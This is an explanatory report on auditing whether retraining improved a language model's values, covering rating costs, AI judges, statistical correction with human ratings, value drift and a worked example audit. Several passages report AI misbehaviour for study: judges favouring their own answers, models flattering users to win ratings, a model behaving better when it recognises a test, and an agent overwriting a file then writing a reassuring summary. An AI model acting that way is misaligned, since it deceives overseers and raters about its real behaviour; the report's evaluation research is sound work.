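For example, if a psychologist charges $20 to write each scenario, a rating costs $1.29 and *s* is 0.2, the best number of ratings per scenario is about eight. If prompts cost almost nothing, one rating per prompt is best, though a few hundred prompts should still have several raters so that the developer can measure how much they agree.

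### What the ratings cost

Huang and colleagues paid their raters at least $15.50 an hour, the California minimum wage at the time. If we assume a comparison takes five minutes, each one costs $1.29 at that rate. Detecting a 53% win rate then takes 182 hours of rating and costs about $2,800, before the platform's fees.

Ratings cost more when annotators work more carefully. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators judged five qualities, wrote a reason for each judgment and checked facts when necessary. Each comparison took them 12 minutes and cost $5, at an average pay of $25 an hour.

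| True win rate | Comparisons | Crowdworkers, $1.29 each | Trained annotators, $5 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 780 | $1,000 | $3,900 |
| 53% | 2,180 | $2,800 | $10,900 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $6,300 | $24,500 |

Those annotators were experienced at evaluating chatbots but weren't specialists in medicine or law. A psychiatrist working at the same pace for an assumed $150 an hour would cost $30 per comparison, or $65,400 for the 53% test. A developer should also order more comparisons than the formula requires, because some may have to be excluded, as 245 of 2,450 were for Mikhailov and colleagues.

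A single test is cheap by the standards of AI development, but the cost becomes a problem when the developer wants separate results for many cases. Comparing four snapshots with the original model, in five languages and on six topics, makes 120 combinations. At 2,180 comparisons each, the developer would need 261,600 comparisons, which would take 21,800 hours and cost about $338,000 with crowdworkers or $1.3 million with trained annotators.

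Even then, 120 tests at 5% significance would produce about six false alarms if nothing had changed. A threshold strict enough to prevent these would require about 2.4 times as many comparisons in each combination. Spreading 2,180 comparisons over all 120 combinations costs only $2,800 and is enough to detect an overall change. But it leaves about 18 comparisons per combination, far too few to judge any of them individually.

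A sensible developer will choose a few combinations beforehand and accept a coarser test of each. Testing five languages with 780 comparisons each would cost about $5,000 with crowdworkers and could detect a 55% win rate in any of them. Showing that the model improved more in French than in English is harder, because both win rates are uncertain. Detecting a three-point gap between two languages takes about 4,400 comparisons in each.

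Ratings cost even more when the model works as an agent, because the rater has to read a long record of everything it did, such as searching a company's files and sending emails. If each record takes half an hour to read (again an assumption), comparing two takes an hour, and the 53% test costs about $33,800 at the crowdworkers' wage. Skimming is risky because the important difference may be a single email among hundreds of harmless steps. An AI summary would save time, but the rater would then be judging only what the summary included.

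### The cheap substitute

AI judges cost far less. According to *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 judgments by GPT-4 cost about $4,000, or four cents each. At that price, the 261,600 comparisons would cost about $10,500 instead of $338,000.

If the AI judge resembles the feedback model, the test is as circular as the training. A judge from another company is more independent, but it may still share the feedback model's bias toward long or flattering answers.

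*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which made an early case for AI judges, had too little data to establish how strongly they favour their own answers. Larger studies in 2026 have measured this tendency, and some tried to account for the possibility that a judge's own answers really are better.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the models' names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. (This slightly overstates the favouritism, because the other judges push an answer down whenever they move their own up. Allowing for that gives about 1.07 places.)

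Judges' bias toward their own answers is better measured by comparing their rankings of those answers with other judges' rankings, because counting how often each judge preferred its own answers would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the panel as a whole also ranked it first by a wide margin. Two Qwen models might have looked unbiased because they seldom ranked their own answers above others, but they still ranked those answers higher than the other judges did.

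Showing the models' names reduced the effect by less than a tenth, so the judges were probably responding to style or reasoning rather than to the names. Judges also ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished the blinded review by physicians, so we don't yet know which judges' rankings are closer to a doctor's.

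In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest that uncertainty explains much of the earlier evidence that AI judges favour their own answers. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may not recognise the right answer either, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge chose it less often. In reruns of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

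Some bias remained. On one set of general instructions, the excess preference was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, but 11.9 percentage points for a much larger one. (Other AI models decided which answers were worse, so that figure isn't fully independent either.)

Uncertainty could also explain part of the result in Ansari and colleagues. An uncertain judge would rank answers almost at random, which would lift a weak model's own answers towards the middle. But GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were already near the middle of the overall ranking, and as a judge it ranked them almost three places higher than the other judges did. Random error wouldn't do that, so GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have preferred its own way of answering.

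AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained no commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, but that ratio compares rare mistakes, since 97% of its verdicts were correct.

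Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in yes-or-no checks, which is a problem for a test based on win rates. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and it was stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. The bias there was measured against the majority vote of five AI judges rather than of doctors.

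PRIMEAPE used human choices as the standard for evaluating AI judges. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored that model more than people did, especially on overall quality and naturalness. Ten of the 12 judges also chose longer answers more often than people did.

All these studies compared different models, whereas a before-and-after test compares two versions of one model. A judge biased towards its own model family may favour both versions equally, in which case the bias would cancel out. It won't cancel out if training has made the new version's answers more like the judge's own, which could happen if the new version was trained on a related model's judgments.

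Using several AI judges helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In PRIMEAPE, however, panels agreed with people no better than the best single judge did.

### Correcting AI ratings with human ones

A developer doesn't have to choose between people and AI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off, which is that a small set of human ratings gives a noisy estimate and a large set of AI ratings gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two, using the human ratings to measure the AI's average error and remove it:

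1. The AI judge rates every pair of answers.
2. The developer draws some of the pairs at random, and people rate those without seeing the AI's verdicts.
3. On those pairs, the developer subtracts the AI's win rate for the new model from the human one.
4. The developer adds this difference to the AI's win rate on all the pairs.

Suppose an AI judge rates 10,000 pairs and prefers the new model in 61% of them. People rate 1,000 of those pairs and prefer the new model in 53%, while the AI judge prefers it in 60% of the same 1,000. The AI judge's rate is 7 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected win rate for all 10,000 pairs is 61% − 7 points = 54%. The correction reduces the new model's margin above 50% from 11 points to 4.

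The human ratings alone would have given 53%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the AI and the people agreed on 850 of the 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 1.25 points. The AI's ratings make the estimate more precise, and the human ratings remove the AI's bias. The correction doesn't require anyone to know why the AI was wrong. However, it moves the result towards what these raters would say, so if flattery sways them, it will also distort the corrected win rate.

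A refinement gives the AI's ratings less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. If *N* is the number of pairs that the AI rates, *n* the number that people rate and ρ the correlation between the two sets of ratings, the refined estimate is as precise as one from

*n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

human ratings. Here ρ² is about 0.49, so the 1,000 human ratings do the work of about 1,800. At $1.29 per human rating and four cents per AI rating, the combined test costs about $1,700, compared with $2,300 for 1,800 human ratings. With trained annotators at $5, it costs $5,400 instead of $9,000. The method therefore saves more when the human ratings are expensive.

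*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a closely related estimator to plan such studies. To match 200 human ratings when ρ² is 0.7, a developer could combine 65 human ratings with 2,000 AI ratings, or 100 with 400. Additional AI ratings replace fewer and fewer human ratings, because the number of human ratings can't fall below the original target multiplied by 1 − ρ², which is 60 in this example.

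### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often skip the correction when an AI judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics. A panel of six AI judges then scored the same essays. On a random sample, the panel's agreement with the human scores was a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Yet the panel's uncorrected scores differed significantly between topics in three of the six pairs.

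Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each time drawing 120 essays at random for human scoring. The uncorrected scores gave the false finding every time, because they don't depend on which essays are drawn. The corrected analysis gave a false finding in 3.7% of draws.

In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range people usually find reassuring. This is probably because a small, steady bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no ratings, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81.

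A judge's bias can also hide an improvement. Arawjo simulated a chatbot whose new instructions made its feedback better but shorter, and a judge that favored longer feedback. The judge's scores showed no difference between the old and new versions. Correcting them with human ratings of 15 items per version put the new version ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true difference of 1.5.

### When the correction saves nothing

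If the AI's ratings don't correlate with people's, ρ² is zero and the developer needs as many human ratings as before. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method becomes worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4, where each human rating is as informative as about one and a half would be without the AI's ratings. Below about 0.2, the gain is too small to justify using the method. The method also needs enough human ratings to estimate the AI's error, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version of the model.

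Questions of value may often fall below these thresholds because people's ratings are noisy. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If, as before, each pair has one right answer and raters make independent errors, each rater's choices have a correlation of about 0.51 with the right answers. Even an AI judge that was always right would then have a ρ² of only 0.26, which would reduce the 2,180 human ratings to about 1,610 at best. A judge only as accurate as one of the raters would reduce them to about 2,030.

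An AI judge could match human ratings more closely if it also predicted the mistakes raters share, such as favoring confident answers, but only because the ratings it is trying to match include those mistakes. So AI judges save the most human ratings on questions where people largely agree, and the fewest on contested questions, where a developer most wants human ratings.

A developer can still save a little by having people rate more of the items that the AI predicts poorly. Kim considers 1,000 items, half with a ρ² of 0.8 and half with a ρ² of 0.3. Having people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total, matches 200 human ratings. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101. The developer must fix the two sampling rates beforehand and weight each rating according to its sampling rate.

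### Rules for an audit

If a before-and-after test uses AI judges, an auditor should first check where they came from. Each judge should belong to a different model family from both the model under test and the feedback model. This is a minimum requirement, because models from different companies may still have learned from similar data or from each other's outputs.

The next check is whether the judge agrees with people on value-laden items specifically. If it agrees with them on 90% of 800 simple requests and 55% of 200 moral dilemmas, its overall agreement is 83%, but it does little better than chance on the dilemmas. Gaps like this do occur. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on weighted kappa, depending on the quality they were judging.

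The developer should finish adjusting the judge on separate data before drawing the human sample. If someone rewords the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with the raters, the judge will look more accurate on those items than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The sample must also be random, because the simple correction is not valid if the developer picks interesting cases or ones on which the AI seems unsure. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) has a method for choosing which models to compare next based on earlier results, but most versions of the correction assume that the developer fixed the sampling scheme in advance.

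Each new version of the model needs its own random sample of human ratings, because training changes the model's answers and therefore the judge's mistakes. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, the judge accepted far more wrong answers after two rounds of training. Suppose the judge overrates the first retrained version by 7 points and the next by 12, because further training has taught it to give answers the judge overrates. A developer who reuses the 7-point correction will report a win rate 5 points too high, which is enough to make the new version look clearly better than the original even if people like it no better.

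## Telling an improvement from a mere shift

Suppose blind raters prefer a retrained model's answers in 54% of comparisons, and there are enough comparisons to rule out chance. The win rate doesn't show which of the model's values changed, or whether any did, because very different changes can produce the same figure.

| What training changed | How the win rate comes to 54% |
| --- | --- |
| A smoother style in every answer | 54% everywhere |
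| Much better advice in one answer out of ten, nothing else | 90% on those answers, 50% on the rest |
| Worse advice in one answer out of ten, and a smoother style elsewhere | 30% on those answers, 56.7% on the rest |

Only the second model has better values, and the third has worse ones. To tell the models apart, a developer has to find out what changed in each and check that change against the standard it set before training.

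### Measuring which way a model moved

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through training. They took 550 questions from prompts that PRISM's participants had written, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

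The average probabilities for a topic describe the model's stance on it. Drift magnitude is the change in one of them between two points in training:

drift = probability of the stance afterwards − probability beforehand

Drift time is the share of the training steps that a stance needs to get close to its highest or lowest level.

The largest drifts came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, it became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant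 WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues seem to overstate their finding that later training on preference pairs had little effect, since supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 or 27 points, depending on the algorithm. But their explanation for the generally smaller drifts is useful. In two widely used preference collections, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs whose answers took opposite stances, one common algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), made the model 53 points more supportive of immigration, though another still had little effect. So if a developer trains on ordinary preference pairs and the win rate rises, the first explanation to consider is that the model's style changed.

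The models in that study were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. "Neutral" also covers both a balanced account of the arguments and a polite refusal to discuss them, and most people would value those two responses very differently.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and trained three models on them using five sequences of methods. Their measure is

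agreement score = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

For example, a model that gives the Democratic majority's answer to 120 questions, the Republican majority's to 60 and some other answer to 20 scores 120/180, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means a model matches each majority equally often.

When the training data leaned towards one group, the models leaned even further towards it on reworded versions of the training questions. On new questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less. Having the model reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, although its opinions still followed the mix of the data.

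Liu and colleagues also used the resulting models as teachers. Smaller models trained on a teacher's answers to 5,000 school mathematics problems picked up some of its political, educational or religious leaning, even though the problems contained no opinions. Self-feedback training might likewise shift a model's values when the training data looks neutral, so it's worth measuring stance even then.

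Two models with similar scores may also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. The researchers told models that leaned Democratic to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Those that had leaned Democratic since the first stage of training switched on 14% of questions, versus 39% for those that started out neutral. Part of this gap may reflect how strongly each model leaned at the end, because the comparison grouped together all scores above 0.6. The researchers trained the models on deliberately slanted data and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so the size of these effects in an ordinary chatbot is unknown.

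### Why a direction is not a verdict

A 38-point rise in neutral answers could be even-handedness or evasion if the question is about immigration, but it would clearly be a mistake if the question is whether vaccines cause autism. Liu and colleagues consider a score of 0.5 desirable because people with many different views use the same model. That standard is reasonable, but it is the researchers' judgment rather than a result of the measurement, and it works badly on questions where the majority of one group is wrong about the facts.

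The developer therefore has to write down before training, for each topic, which direction would count as better and where the model shouldn't move at all. Such a list is hard to make complete. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They then tested each model on 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. The score for a value was the fraction of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed, so a model that followed a value in 60% of scenarios before training and 70% afterwards scored 0.25.

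Training on one value often changed how closely the model followed others. The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted them better (about 0.45), but still left most of the variation unexplained. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Tests of only kindness and tact would miss this change.

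### Asking what an answer expresses

People can also help measure the direction of a change. The developer can ask them a descriptive question, such as how strongly an answer expresses concern for others, separately from the evaluative question of which answer is better.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used descriptive questions to check whether a chatbot could adapt its advice to a person's values. In their study, 51 participants each read ten answers to invented dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone wonders whether to propose a family care rota that might embarrass the exhausted aunt who looks after their grandmother. Half the answers came from an ordinary model and half from the same model prompted to favour two particular values. Participants scored how strongly each answer emphasised each of six values, from 1 to 6.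 The researchers told them to ignore whether they agreed with the advice or cared about the value. They did not ask participants whether an answer reflected their own values, because the replies would also depend on the answer's other qualities.

The values named in the prompt scored 4.44 in the ordinary answers and 4.62 in the prompted ones, a rise of 0.19 before rounding. Other values relevant to the dilemma rose by 0.01, and irrelevant ones didn't change. This pattern is encouraging, because participants who gave higher marks to answers they liked would have raised all the scores. But the rise is small, and the reported *p*-value of 0.031 implies a standard error of about 0.09, so the true rise could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36. The study compared a model with and without a prompt, and nobody has shown that raters would notice the effects of retraining equally well.

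Participants rated even the irrelevant values 3.2 on average, slightly above "a little emphasis". A score of 3.2 for honesty therefore means little by itself, and only the difference in scores between the old and new answers is informative.

Combining the two kinds of question separates cases that a win rate runs together.

| | Raters prefer the new answers | Raters don't prefer the new answers |
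| --- | --- | --- |
| New answers express the intended value more strongly | Evidence of improvement, if the developer chose the value beforehand | The model moved as intended, but raters see no benefit or dislike the result |
| New answers don't express it more strongly | Raters like something else, such as the style | No sign that the training worked |

Different people should answer the two questions, since someone who has just picked an answer may credit it with every virtue on the list. Human raters answering the descriptive question should also be told to give no credit for naming a value and to judge only what the answer recommends and why. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave the AI rater in their study this instruction. Without it, raters might give credit to a model that was trained on a constitution and learned to write "I respect your right to decide" before giving the same bossy advice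 as before.

### Recovering the principles behind raters' choices

A developer who has only collected preferences can still investigate what the raters rewarded. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run constitutional AI backwards, starting from people's choices and looking for principles that would explain them:

1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the rater's choice, and suggests principles that fit, such as "select the more polite output".
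2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The researchers keep the principles whose votes best match the raters' choices.
5. A language model judges new pairs using only this short list. The share of human choices it reproduces shows how well the list predicts them.

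The last step provides limited evidence because language models already agree with many human choices without a list of principles. On ordinary data, the recovered principles didn't improve GPT-4o's agreement with people. Findeis and colleagues created a harder test by reversing every human choice. GPT-4o then matched 34% of the reversed choices on its own and 61% with the recovered principles. The method can therefore find principles that the model doesn't follow by default.

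Some of the principles it found, such as the preference for numbered lists, have nothing to do with values. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers, that principle was relevant to 45.5% of comparisons and matched 62.3% of the choices in them. Suppose a retrained model uses the numbered list in all of those comparisons and is otherwise equal to the old one. Its win rate against the old model would be 0.455 × 62.3% + 0.545 × 50%, or 55.6%.

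Other principles do concern values, and following them may raise a model's ratings with one group of raters and lower them with another. PRISM's raters chose the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" in 58% of the relevant comparisons, but Chatbot Arena's raters did so in only 41%. If training made a model more neutral and less informative, PRISM's raters might well report an improvement and Chatbot Arena's a decline.

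The method may also explain differences between groups of raters. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants from one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high. The principles recovered from 30 of these participants' choices mostly favoured concise answers, so an apparent cultural difference in values may be a preference for short answers. But with so few choices, the researchers had to test the principles on the same data they were derived from.

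Findeis and colleagues caution that several lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that raters had those principles in mind. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* adds that different language models can find different principles in the same data, and that a list doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. It would be sensible to have two unrelated models look for principles in half of the comparisons, test those principles on the other half, and trust mainly those that both found.

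### What rated answers cannot reveal

All these methods depend on answers that somebody has seen. Suppose raters read 2,200 of the new model's answers and none encourages self-harm. If the model encourages it at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no example is (1 − *p*)^2200, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/2,200, or 0.14%. The result is therefore compatible with up to about 1,400 such answers per million. This limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, not to languages, topics or kinds of user that the prompts left out.

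Ratings of answers are an even weaker test of a model's values when the model works as an agent. The model may overwrite a colleague's file and, forty steps later, write a closing message that sounds honest and is pleasant to read. A rater who sees only that message would judge how it is written and miss the overwritten file.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment from Anthropic's account of that model. When the researchers inhibited internal representations linked to the model's awareness of being evaluated, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Most other evaluations changed little. Human raters can't correct for this effect because they don't know what the model would have written outside the test.

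In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### What developers relied on in 2026

System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, show what evidence they use to judge its values. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic used reports from people who tried the model before release, automated monitoring of its use within the company, a review of the training data and an "automated behavioral audit". Claude also reviewed the assessment. In June, Anthropic used the same kinds of evidence for Claude Sonnet 5. In July, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the basis of the automated audit.

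hugobowne's summary in *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how this audit worked for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. People wrote about 1,150 scenarios, and an AI model explored them in 2,300 sessions with the model under test. The exploring model could play the user, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate AI judge then scored the behaviour on roughly 30 qualities. Such an audit covers far more situations than a few thousand human comparisons, including simulated work with tools, but it relies on an AI judge to evaluate the behaviour.

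Anthropic tested whether such a judge would favour conversations it was told Claude had written. This label raised Mythos Preview's scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10, according to hugobowne in *Section 4b*. The result is only partly reassuring, because the judges that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even without labels.

Better behaviour does not necessarily make a model safer, either. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

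OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests. Some of these requests came from real use, and OpenAI had people write others to try to provoke a harmful answer.

In this evidence, people seem to contribute mostly by writing scenarios, attacking the model and reporting problems, and rarely by making blind comparisons of the old and new versions. Their work is valuable, but it doesn't show whether people outside the company would judge the new model's behavior to be better. One remedy would be to have blind raters compare how the old and new models behaved in a random sample of audit sessions, then use their verdicts to correct the AI judge's scores.

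### A worked audit

In this invented audit, a developer retrained a chatbot using the judgments of a close copy of it. Before training, the developer wrote down one goal, that the chatbot should do more to help users make up their own minds, and specified no preferred direction on political topics. After training, two people marked the comparisons in which one answer was more flattering, without knowing the votes or which model had written each answer. They marked 550 comparisons, and the new model had written the more flattering answer in all of them.

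| Evidence | Result for the new version |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own judge | Wins 72% |
| Blind raters, all 2,200 comparisons | Wins 54% |
| Blind raters, the 550 comparisons with a more flattering new answer | Wins 64.5% |
| Blind raters, the other 1,650 comparisons | Wins 50.5% |
| Stance on 11 political topics | Moved on two |

The 72% is no evidence of improvement, because training rewarded the model for pleasing this kind of judge. The 54% is better evidence. With 2,200 independent comparisons, the standard error is 1.07 points, so the 4-point lead over 50% is 3.8 standard errors. If repeated raters and prompts multiplied the variance by 2.85, as in the earlier example, the lead would still be 2.2 standard errors, so raters probably do prefer the new version.

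The next step is to find where the lead comes from. The flattering comparisons are a quarter of the total, and the new version leads by 14.5 points there. The rest are three quarters, with a lead of half a point:

0.25 × 14.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 points

About nine tenths of the lead therefore comes from comparisons in which the new answer flatters the user more. Those answers may also have been longer or clearer, so flattery may not be why raters preferred them. But raters are known to reward agreement, and more agreement is not part of the developer's goal.

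In the other 1,650 comparisons, the standard error is 1.23 points, which puts the true win rate between about 48% and 53%. That range is compatible with a small improvement, a small decline or no change. A test of this size would miss a true win rate of 52% more often than not, so the auditor can't conclude that the model failed to improve.

The judge's figure is still useful for comparison. Even if the judge had preferred all 550 flattering answers, it would still have had to choose the new version in 62.7% of the other comparisons to reach 72% overall (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 62.7 = 72). Raters chose it in only 50.5% of those. So flattery can't account for all of the judge's preference for the new version. The judge must also be rewarding something that people don't notice or don't value, and the developer should find out what before using it again.

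The probability of a neutral answer on immigration fell from 0.70 to 0.55, and the probability of a supportive answer on drug policy rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Suppose each change has a standard error of 0.04. With 11 topics and three stances, the audit makes 33 comparisons, so a cautious auditor would require a change of about 3.2 standard errors instead of the usual two. These changes are 3.8 and 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the developer had set no standard for either topic, and it would be too late to decide now that less neutral answers on immigration are better.

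The model's values shifted, but there is no proof that they improved. The developer's stated goal was to help users make up their own minds, and nobody asked the raters whether the new version did that. The raters' preference for the new version would be enough to show improvement only if the goal had been to please them.

Other results would have reversed the verdict. The most direct evidence of improvement would be descriptive ratings showing that the new answers did more to help users decide for themselves, along with a clear win in the comparisons without extra flattery, say 55% of the 1,650. The developer could also remove the flattery from the 550 new answers and have fresh raters compare them with the old ones. If the edited answers still won 60%, their content would be the likelier reason for the lead, and if that content also helped users decide, the case for improvement would be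 strong. But if the new version had won only 45% of the 1,650 comparisons, or had scored lower on helping users decide, the auditor should have reported that the model probably got worse, whatever the overall win rate.
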